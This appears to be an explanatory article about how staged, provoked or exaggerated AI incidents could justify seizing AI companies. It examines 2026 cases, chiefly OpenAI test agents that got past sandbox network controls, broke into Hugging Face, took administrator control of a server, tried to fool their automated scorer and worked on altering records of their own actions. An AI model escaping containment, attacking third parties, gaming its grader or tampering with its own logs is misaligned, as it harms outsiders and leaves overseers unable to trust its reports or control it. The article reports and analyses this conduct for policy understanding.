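# Staged or Exaggerated AI Incidents as Grounds for Seizing Control of AI

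## What counts as a staged, provoked or exaggerated AI incident

A staged or exaggerated AI incident is an event that someone knowingly misrepresents, either as the act of an AI system beyond human control or as more dangerous than it was. A government, a company or a faction inside either could use such an event to justify shutting down, restricting, directing or taking over the companies that build AI. The misrepresentation might not be discovered in time to prevent this.

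AI companies expect a serious incident to have political consequences. According to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), Axios reported in October 2026 that senior leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were rehearsing how the public and Washington might turn on them after a "catastrophic AI event", most likely a cyberattack. They were preparing for a real disaster, but anyone who wanted that political reaction could also conclude that such an event would produce it.

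### Basic terms

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that trains the most capable AI models. According to PolicyRisk's summary, SB 53, California's 2025 law on these companies, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Training a model requires compute, the chips and data centers used to train and run models. It produces weights, the stored numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who has the weights and enough compute can run the model.

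An agent is an AI model that its operators have set up to take actions, such as running code, as well as answer questions. Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep a model away from outside systems. Model escape means that a model acts outside its sandbox, as OpenAI (2026) reported of its own test models in July 2026. It does not imply that the model copied its weights elsewhere, which is a stronger claim. A developer can stop an escaped model that still runs on the developer's machines by switching them off, but this may not stop a copy running on somebody else's machines.

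Loss of control is a situation in which the people responsible for an AI system cannot direct or stop it. Published definitions differ widely on how severe the situation must be. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, applies the term when human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a stricter definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". *Signals in the Noise* (2026) uses a broader definition that technically includes a chatbot getting around one of its guardrails, as well as a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown and acquires resources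 worldwide. Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, found the same variation in the literature and proposed distinguishing deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

Because "loss of control" is a vague term, a speaker can use it to exaggerate an event without saying anything false. An official who announces a "loss of control" after a chatbot ignores a guardrail is correct under the loosest definition, but most listeners will picture something much closer to the strictest.

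### Four kinds of false or inflated incident

| Kind | Definition | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| Staged | People fabricate an event, or secretly carry it out themselves, and present it as the act of an AI system. | Officials have a contractor disrupt a port's computers, then announce that a company's AI agent did it. |
| Provoked | Someone deliberately sets up or allows real AI misbehavior in order to use it. | An executive learns that a test agent will probably get out of its sandbox, leaves the fault alone, and calls for emergency rules once it does. |
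| Exaggerated | Someone knowingly overstates the severity, autonomy or continuing danger of a real event. | An agent opens files it had no permission to read, and engineers stop it within the hour. A minister announces that it is still at large. |
| Misattributed | Someone blames a real event on the wrong culprit. | Criminals rob a bank's network. Investigators find AI-written code and conclude that an AI acted alone. |

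Misattribution can be an honest mistake, while staging, provocation and exaggeration all require somebody to know the truth and hide it. Proof that a claim was false is therefore not proof of a plot. An honest misattribution becomes a pretext, a stated reason that hides the real one, if the people making the claim learn who was responsible but keep blaming the AI because it suits them. An incident can also combine these kinds, for example if an executive allows an agent to escape and then exaggerates how far it got.

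Provocation is the hardest of the four to tell apart from ordinary safety work, because developers routinely set up misbehavior on purpose to study it. SB 53 deals with part of this problem. The law's "critical safety incidents", as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists them, cover access to or theft of weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. According to a bill analysis from the California State Assembly, deception counts only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exception does not cover incidents that kill or injure people, so a provoked incident with casualties could still qualify. The exception also depends on how the developer designed the test, whereas provocation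 in the sense used here depends on what someone meant to do with the result. A developer that elicits deception in a test has provoked an incident if it conceals the set-up and presents the behavior as spontaneous, but not if it publishes the behavior as a test result.

Exaggeration is easiest to see against a graded scale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out warning levels from 0 to 5, with level 5 reserved for a "fundamental compromise of control mechanisms" in which corrective measures are ineffective and harm occurs at scale. An official who announces level 5 when the evidence supports level 1 is exaggerating. But nobody is required to use this scale or any other. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, so an official who overstates an event does not contradict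 any settled standard.

Both governments and companies face this accusation. *Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?* (Hussain, 2026) reported on an investigation claiming that OpenAI and Anthropic hyped "rogue AI" scares while building a case for rules that only the largest companies could afford. Even if the two companies would gain from such rules, that would not show they knew their warnings were overstated.

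All four kinds differ from the opportunistic use of a genuine incident. Suppose an AI agent disables a hospital's records system, and a minister describes the event accurately but uses the alarm to move government AI contracts to a political ally. Investigators can expose a staged attack by finding out who carried it out, but here they would find no false claim to correct. Critics would have to argue that the remedy does not fit the harm. Sincere fear can also produce a remedy that does not fit the harm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warned that an overcorrection in response to AI danger could lead to "an entrenched totalitarian regime", which could happen without anyone lying about an incident.

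### Shutdown, restriction, commandeering and nationalization

A government that accepts a claim of rogue AI can respond in several ways, and they differ in what the government ends up holding.

A government can order a shutdown, which requires a developer to stop running or training a model. The developer keeps its weights, staff and compute, and the government gains only the stoppage. The office of US Representative Lieu published a call for an AI "kill switch" after the July 2026 escape.

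A government can restrict a company by limiting what it may release, or to whom. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two new Anthropic models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban included the company's own foreign employees. The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

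Commandeering goes further. A government directs a private company's staff, models or compute without owning the company. The United States came close to this on February 24, 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel the company to let the military use its technology on the government's terms. The dispute was over contract limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance and did not involve an AI incident.

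*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes two powers under that law. One gives the government priority in buying a product the company already sells, and its use is routine. The other forces a company to accept contracts and lets the president allocate its services, and is largely untested. Rozenshtein doubts that this second power clearly covers the most intrusive demand, retraining a model to remove its safety restrictions, because a retrained model looks like a new product. But he argues that Hegseth did not need to win in court, only to make the threat credible enough to change the company's behavior.

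Nationalization means that the government takes ownership of a company or its assets. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* places it at the far end of a continuum that starts with mandatory reporting, then moves to government permission for certain training runs and releases, and then to the merging of company and state operations. Nationalization becomes a serious option only when the government finds those measures inadequate, or after a crisis. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) adds that a government could centralize AI development without nationalizing any company and get a similar result in practice. Someone looking to exploit an incident might therefore prefer commandeering, which can deliver most of what ownership would and avoids some of the disputes over compensation and constitutional limits that nationalization would cause.

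### The chain from motive to check

A false claim has to pass through several steps before it ends in control of AI. First, someone has a motive, because they stand to gain from controlling AI or from a rival losing control of it. They then make a claim about a real or fabricated event, typically that an AI caused it, acted without human direction and remains dangerous. Enough people have to believe the claim, especially those whose consent or silence is needed for the next step. An official can then use a legal power, often an emergency power, which is available only when an official finds that an emergency exists. The official uses that power to take control, either for the length of the emergency or permanently. At some point, people outside the group making the claim may act as a check, if they examine the evidence and have the authority to stop or reverse the process.

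The process stops if any step fails. A hoax fails if nobody believes it, or if the public believes it but the law gives officials no power to act on it. Unlike the other steps, the check can come at any point, but it is less useful the later it comes. The June 2026 restriction gives a rough idea of how quickly an order can take effect and how long it can take to lift. The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. and took effect at once. The government lifted it eighteen days later, on June 30, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). During that time, Anthropic still held its own models, could test the government's claim against them and was working with the officials concerned. After a takeover, a developer might have none of those advantages.

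### Why AI is an unusual pretext

When an AI incident is used to justify a seizure, the alleged culprit is also the asset to be seized. If a model is said to be out of control, the obvious remedy is to transfer the model, its weights and its compute to a safer custodian, and the accuser can volunteer. By contrast, a government that falsely blames a foreign power for an attack does not gain control of that power's army by making the accusation. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that exclusive access to sufficiently advanced AI could help a small group seize a state, so the model may be very valuable to people who would misuse it.

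The overlap has some precedent, since a state that accuses a bank of fraud can end up owning the bank and its books. But a bank is worth little without its staff and customers, whereas anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough compute can run the model.

A government that seizes a developer's systems can also gain control of the evidence, because those systems normally hold the logs that would show what a model did. Even before a takeover, few people can see those logs. Somani and colleagues found that detecting loss of control relies on developers' own testing and monitoring, with limited validation by independent evaluators. California's public annual report on critical safety incidents will not make up for this because, according to Mayer Brown, it contains only anonymized and aggregated information.

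Outside investigators depend on the developer's consent for access. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises examining the July 2026 incident, under terms that let OpenAI redact non-public information. They took no payment for the assessment and reported that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their access was generous by current standards. The developer and a government that wants control may together hold nearly all the evidence about an incident, though the developer has reason to downplay it and the government has reason to exaggerate it.

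### Whether it has ever happened

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of a government seizing an AI company, its models or its compute after someone staged an AI incident. The lack of known hoaxes is weak evidence that this has never happened, since a successful hoax would look like a genuine incident. The lack of seizures is stronger evidence, because a government can hardly nationalize a frontier developer in secret. The Cairo Review assessed both leading AI powers in mid-2026 and judged the United States "not close to formal nationalization" and China more inclined to steer its private labs than to take them over.

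The June 2026 restriction is the closest real case, though only a loose match. It was based on a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If those tests are sound, the jailbreak exposed nothing unique to Fable 5. But Anthropic had an interest in restoring its product. By its account, the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the public has never been able to compare the two sides' evidence.

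Based on what is known, this case fits none of the four kinds. The bypass was real, and people carried it out, so nobody was blaming an AI for acting on its own. To count as exaggeration, officials would have to have known they were overstating the danger. No public evidence shows that they did, and Anthropic called the directive a "misunderstanding". Still, a government restricted two frontier models three days after their release, based on a risk claim that their developer disputed and outsiders could not examine. Anthropic later noted that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak.

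## The 2026 rogue-agent incidents and the dispute over how they were described

Three weeks after the US government lifted its restriction on Anthropic's models, OpenAI announced that AI agents in one of its own tests had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In the June case, people had used a model to find software flaws, but nobody appeared to have told these agents to attack anyone, and reporters and lawmakers soon called them "rogue". The two companies agree on the main facts of the intrusion. Commentators still disagree about whether OpenAI exaggerated the event, played it down or blamed the wrong culprit, and a deliberately false claim would raise the same questions.

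### How the Hugging Face intrusion unfolded

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's August 26 technical report. OpenAI staff were running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. To measure the models' full ability, they disabled some of the safeguards that normally block hacking. They relied on a sandbox to keep the agents away from the internet.

That kind of sandbox had already failed in May. Agents in earlier training runs began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that OpenAI provided for installing software, and by May 26 some had used it to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI saw part of this at the time. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The server went down on July 4 under heavy agent traffic. The next day, responders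 discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the server offline, blocked the weaknesses they had found and resumed the tests on July 7.

Agents reached the internet again on July 8. Over the following days they collected publicly visible login credentials for Hugging Face accounts. Between July 11 and 13, they used those credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to get into part of its production systems, where they copied limited internal data and four private code repositories. About 1,200 agents used an improvised message board during this period and roughly 700 of them joined the attack, according to Wijk and colleagues, the outside researchers who studied the agents' transcripts.

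Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to "an autonomous AI agent system". By then the company had reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know which model powered the system. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

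On July 19, another alert led OpenAI to agents tampering with its internal systems. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face on July 20 and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the outside account. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on July 21, and four days later it stopped all training and use of the internal research model that had done most of the hacking.

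The incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face was a model escape, and it fits the broader definitions of loss of control but not the strictest one. Nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack for about a week, but its staff could shut the models down once they found out.

### Other incidents that year

Three more disclosures followed within about two weeks. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* compares the four cases and shows that only the Hugging Face agents broke out of anything. In the others, testers had given the agents internet access, by mistake or on purpose.

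| Incident | How the agents reached the internet | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 8–13 | They got past the sandbox's network controls. | They broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| Anthropic, disclosed in late July | Irregular, an outside testing firm, gave them access by mistake. | They gained unauthorized access to three organizations' production systems. |
| OpenAI, disclosed in early August | Irregular gave them access by mistake. | They appeared to exploit a basic flaw in a real website and used credentials they found. |
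| UK AI Security Institute, July 25–28 | The institute gave them access on purpose. | They tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, using fake identities. |

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the other two. The institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known real-world harm. Here a government ran the agents, held the evidence, and published an account that reflected badly on its own testing.

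Agents had misbehaved inside AI companies before July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a May 2026 study by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by escaping sandboxes and trying to cover their tracks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied internal models and non-public information for the study.

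More of OpenAI's incidents came out in September. On September 7, Collins (2026) reported in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* that the company had kept quiet about agents taking over a German wiki forum. OpenAI called the agents' behavior "misalignment", a term for AI behavior that departs from what its developers intended. On September 25, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), the company said it had notified dozens of third parties about agents that bypassed access controls, used exposed credentials or posted unwanted material on other people's websites. It called the unwanted posts "agent spam".

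The same day, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026) reported in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* that the company would not say when the agents had posted the images or whether the images identified real people. By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Zahn noted in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that these included four Australian government bodies.

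### Did OpenAI overstate the incident for publicity?

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, urged skepticism in *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story* (2026). He compared the announcement with the February 2019 launch of GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI declared too risky to release. That declaration attracted wide attention, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company that July. Thickstun argues that investors take a warning that a model is dangerous as a sign that it is powerful. Wilkins (2026) took up the argument in *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI*, on the news site Futurism, and accused OpenAI of scare tactics, though he left open whether its story would hold up.

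The GPT-2 episode suggests that OpenAI can profit from alarm, but it does not show that the company's account of what happened in July was false, or even that the 2019 warning led Microsoft to invest.

Security researchers described the attack as noisy, old-fashioned and preventable, according to *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026). Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University, one of the researchers, said that in some cases "the front door was left open". OpenAI had called the incident "unprecedented", and one of its engineering leads later told a security conference that it was a "watershed moment for computer security". These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers were judging the techniques, while OpenAI's claim of novelty was mainly about a large group of agents working together without human direction. The agents also found some previously unknown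 vulnerabilities, so not all of their methods were old.

Some of the wildest descriptions came from outside the company. The journalist Eoin Higgins recounts several of them in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026). US Representative Ted Lieu wrote that the agents had a leader and "kamikaze agents", and a widely cited blog post described a series of agent "civilizations", the last of which took over part of OpenAI. Higgins calls that last claim preposterous, but it has some factual basis, because OpenAI reported that agents had gained administrator control of a group of machines in its research environment. The word "civilization" suggests something much larger, but the rebuttal alone could leave readers thinking that nothing of the kind happened.

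Higgins also argues, in *There are no “rogue” AI agents* (2026), that the agents did unexpected things but nobody had restricted them. By OpenAI's account, this is wrong about the Hugging Face attack, because network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet on July 9 and the agent then found a way around them. The later disclosures support his claim better. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded some models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied".

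There is little evidence for the stronger claim that the whole affair was a marketing stunt. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called the idea ridiculous, pointing out that OpenAI had lost control of its models, that they had hacked one of its partners and that the company had failed to notice for days. The disclosure also hurt OpenAI, which by November faced inquiries from a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, according to *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI may have described an embarrassing event in flattering terms, but there is no sign that it wanted the event to happen.

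### Did OpenAI understate it or disclose it late?

The opposite complaint gained support as the year went on. In its July 28 update, OpenAI reported "a small number of cases" in which models had used exposed credentials on other services: four accounts in the Hugging Face attack and a few more in other tests. Two months later it had notified more than 100 organizations. That figure also covers problems such as spam and service disruption, but anyone who relied on the July update would still have badly underestimated how many outsiders the agents had affected. OpenAI also said in the update that it had found nothing as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion, and that claim still stood in October.

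*Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that OpenAI might not have known about the attack until Hugging Face went public, and suspected that there were other major autonomous incidents nobody had heard of. The September disclosures later revealed more incidents, but did not show that they were major.

OpenAI's first statement also made its monitoring sound better than it was. On July 21 it wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". According to its August report, the alert on July 19 concerned separate activity inside OpenAI, and staff connected it to Hugging Face only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face had published. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) highlighted the week in which OpenAI did not know what its agents had done, and noted that the company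 had not published the specific prompt it gave them.

The July statement was also wrong about the agents' purpose, which it described as finding the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already generate the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Some had also worked on altering the records of their own actions, which is more troubling than ordinary cheating, particularly for anyone who later relies on those records.

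None of this proves that OpenAI hid what it knew. Much of the delay may reflect slow discovery, since OpenAI admitted responsibility within about a day of making the connection and its later review covered roughly 50 petabytes of data. Two people briefed on the matter told Seetharaman and colleagues in late September that the company was still trying to establish the full scope. The German wiki case is harder to excuse if, as Collins reported, OpenAI knew about it and kept silent for weeks. OpenAI also had reason to be cautious about what it admitted, because the models might have crossed a danger threshold in its own risk policies, as Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*.

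### Was it real but misdescribed?

A third group accepts that the attack happened but objects to the word "rogue". *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He thinks the agents cheated on a test that people had set for them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine on global risks, made a similar argument on September 11 in an analysis whose title blamed human decisions for the breach.

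OpenAI disabled safeguards, trained the main model to be highly persistent and resumed testing two days after finding that agents had taken over a server. It also gave the agents some tasks that may have been impossible. Forlini reported that the hardest 22 percent of tasks made up 93 percent of those the agents discussed on their message board. Out-Law, a legal news service, noted that in the British tests AISI had also disabled some safeguards and had not explicitly told its agents what they were not allowed to do online.

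But the claim that people removed the safeguards is only partly true. OpenAI deliberately switched off the filters and refusals that stop a model from hacking, but it left the network barrier on. That barrier was weak, and the agents defeated it. No one had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined in despite recognizing that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

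Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that "rogue" is accurate if it means behavior far outside what OpenAI intended, but misleading if it means that the model had developed malicious goals of its own. This seems the best reading of the evidence. The agents chose the attack, but people created the conditions that made something like it likely. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, wrote that developers had long expected such an incident and still did not know how to prevent one, which makes it harder for OpenAI to treat the attack as a surprise.

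The choice of words affects who gets the blame and what governments do next. Nguyen and colleagues warn that investigators who concentrate on the model's behavior and neglect management's decisions may build the company's defense for it. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that self-serving hype pushes regulators toward the wrong fixes. Better containment and monitoring would address much of the problem if the cause was a poorly built test environment. But a government can more easily argue that the company should no longer hold the model at all if the public believes that an AI rebelled.

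### Could someone have fabricated it?

The order of events is strong evidence that OpenAI did not invent the intrusion. Hugging Face published its account on July 16, and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) covered it on July 20, before the operator was publicly known. To invent the intrusion, OpenAI would have needed Hugging Face to announce a false breach and report it to law enforcement. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events from its own systems, and in late July it published a detailed post-mortem with code and system evidence. The matching credentials then linked its investigation to OpenAI's.

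Hugging Face had a stake in how the attack was interpreted because it promotes openly available AI models. In its disclosure, the company reported that commercial models had refused to help analyze the attack, while an open model had done the analysis. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, later said the incident proved the company's long-held view that AI safety needs openness. Even so, a company that stores other people's data has a lot to lose by announcing a break-in.

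A second possibility is that people carried out a real attack and blamed the agents. Hugging Face's evidence alone cannot rule this out. Its logs showed thousands of automated actions, but a person who told agents to attack could leave a similar trail. Hugging Face said in its July 16 disclosure that the attacker might be using either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open one, and both would be consistent with a human operator. The evidence that nobody ordered the attack comes from inside OpenAI, chiefly from the agents' transcripts. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Because there was so much material, they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

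No public evidence supports the idea that the incident was provoked. OpenAI had several warnings before July 8, which could raise the suspicion that someone let the tests go on in the hope of a useful scandal. But the company patched the server before it restarted the tests, and four days after the attack ended it was asking Hugging Face whether its own data had been affected. Carelessness explains these facts more easily than a plan does. The incident was almost certainly real, but outsiders still depend heavily on OpenAI to know how much the agents did without human direction and how dangerous they were.

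Members of Congress introduced a shutdown bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure and nearly five weeks before its technical report. ABC News ran a wire story that day, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), about an AI that "breaks free of human control". OpenAI was still describing its findings as preliminary, and its published explanation of why the agents had attacked was wrong.

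## Who would gain from staging or inflating an AI incident

Within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, lawmakers, chipmakers and AI companies were all citing the Hugging Face attack in support of policies they wanted. Some stood to gain if the public thought the attack was worse than it was, and others if the public thought it was trivial. Such motives can indicate whose claims need the closest checking and which falsehoods are most likely. But motive alone is not evidence that anyone fabricated or distorted an incident, because nearly everyone with a stake in AI gains from some account of an event like this, including people whose account is true.

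### Why sole control of advanced AI is worth so much

The largest possible gain is political power. In an April 2025 Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain why advanced AI would increase that gain. They mean AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and they considered it far more capable than the systems of the time. Many groups with such AI could keep one another in check, but a group that alone had it might overpower everyone else.

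The three researchers expect access to the best AI models to narrow in two ways. The number of leading AI projects may shrink because training costs keep rising, a project that automates its own research could pull far ahead, and a government might merge projects for security reasons. Within each project, executives or senior officials could demand unrestricted use of the best models while ordinary employees lose it, and automated research would replace many of the people who now work with those models. The few who still had access could develop weapons in secret, break into military systems or outmaneuver their political opponents.

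In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that leaders who try to remove the checks on their power currently depend on many other people, so they need a plausible ideology or justification that supporters can rally behind. AI systems that simply follow orders could replace some of those supporters. A staged AI incident would provide such a justification, so it would be most useful to a group that does not yet control advanced AI and still needs officials, soldiers and judges to cooperate. The group may have little need for a pretext once it controls the AI.

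Forethought also expects less scrutiny in a crisis, so an emergency could serve as cover. The threat of war could rush AI into military use, and a pandemic or political instability could lead a head of state to deploy AI under emergency powers with little oversight. In one of its invented scenarios, a head of state centralizes AI development, gains sole access to the best systems and uses them to launch a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The attack is falsely blamed on a foreign power and used to justify emergency powers.

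This is close to a staged AI incident, except that the leader in the scenario controls the AI before faking the emergency and uses it as a hidden weapon. In a staged rogue-AI incident, the perpetrators would blame the AI in order to gain control of it. None of the report's scenarios involves that, and an illustrative scenario cannot show how likely it is. The report does support the narrower conclusion that control of AI may be valuable enough to tempt people who would not normally take such a risk.

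### Heads of government and security agencies

A head of government could use an AI incident to gain emergency powers and control over companies that had resisted official demands. Exaggerating an incident would be fairly easy, because the leader could claim that secret intelligence shows an AI system is still spreading and refuse to publish it. Staging an attack would require technicians and probably several officials, any of whom might talk. The leader would also need other people to act on the claim. Davidson told AXRP that US military personnel strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to oppose it too, which makes them unlikely to help someone seize power.

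Some leaders have more to lose than to gain from public alarm about AI. President Trump has repeatedly called fears about AI a hoax and put US dominance in the technology ahead of regulation, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. A government that expects AI to bring growth and military strength has reason to play down an incident that might frighten investors. It would also have to explain any sudden change of position, although a real attack would make that easy.

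A security agency would likely gain a bigger budget, wider legal authority and early access to new models. Agencies routinely publish the conclusion of a threat assessment and keep the evidence classified, so an agency could overstate a danger without inventing anything. Legislative committees and rival agencies with access to the same intelligence might object. The developer might also object if it still has its own logs and models and can test the claim, as Anthropic did in June.

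Agencies run AI agents too, and an agency whose agent caused damage would want to hide that. The UK AI Security Institute was open about its own agents, but it is a research body that exists partly to report such findings. An intelligence service would have less reason to be open.

### Leading developers and the charge of regulatory capture

A leading developer could gain from alarm over an incident if it led to rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow, or if investors mistook a model's danger for a sign of its value. The developer is also better placed than anyone else to falsify an incident, because it runs the agents and holds the records of what they did.

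But a developer that reports a frightening incident also invites investigation. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported on September 30 that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was about to demand information in an investigation it had started earlier in the year. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic by October 15. According to the Milwaukee Sun, a senior official said that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was already worried about the companies before the Hugging Face attack, and that the attack made the matter more urgent. A developer that invented an incident to advertise its model's power might have to give the FTC documents that prove the deception, and the FTC can sue companies for deceptive practices.

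Critics usually accuse developers of regulatory capture, which means shaping the rules that govern them for their own benefit. This is a milder charge than fabricating an incident. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing of frontier models and let the government block risky training. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". The charge has some force, because compliance costs weigh more heavily on a small company than on a large one, and a company that helps write the rules can favor requirements it already meets.

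In Amodei's defense, the proposed law would also apply to Anthropic and would let the government stop the company's training runs. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, which might suggest that the concern was not limited to Anthropic. However, their support is weak evidence of good faith, because every large developer could gain from rules that keep new competitors out. Sacks's charge does not show that anyone overstated an incident, because Amodei's plan could favor big companies and still be a sensible response to a real danger.

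Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree to limit AI development. His suspicion is reasonable, because antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. But companies that sincerely wanted to slow down together would need the same exemption, so one cannot tell from the request alone whether a company is sincere.

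### Rivals and the fight over open-weight models

Competitors can also use an incident against one another. The clearest example from 2026 is the dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download. Safety advocates worry about these models because users can sometimes remove the safeguards and nobody can recall every copy. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that open-weight models were thought to be three to six months behind the closed models that attacked Hugging Face. Anyone who wanted to restrict them could therefore argue that they would soon be capable of the same kind of attack.

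On July 24, three days after OpenAI's disclosure, many companies that depend on open models signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. On July 27, dozens of companies led by the chipmaker Nvidia announced a coalition to build open-source AI tools for cyber defense. Nvidia argued that the incident showed why defenders need models they can inspect and run on their own machines. Critics who wanted to restrict open models could have used the same incident to justify a ban.

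Anthropic, which sells closed models, neither signed the letter nor joined the coalition. Amodei replied that he had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and would not support one. He wanted the government to test all models above a certain capability level before release, whether open or closed, and said the tests should determine whether open models are more dangerous. Critics could answer that compulsory testing might burden open developers more, since they cannot withdraw a model if a problem is found after release. But this is a disagreement about policy, and each side could make its case without misstating what had happened at Hugging Face.

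A simple theory of self-interest also explains the list of signatories poorly. OpenAI and Google both sell closed models and might have gained from a ban on open ones, yet both signed the letter after it was first published. They may have had other reasons to sign, such as public goodwill or open models of their own.

A rival could go further and exaggerate the danger of a competitor's model. The June restriction on Anthropic's models began with a report by Amazon researchers, so a report from another company can evidently be enough to start government action. Nothing suggests that those researchers exaggerated. A company that did would risk the competitor repeating the tests and publishing the results, or the government imposing the same restrictions on everyone, including the accuser.

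### Foreign states, campaigners and investors

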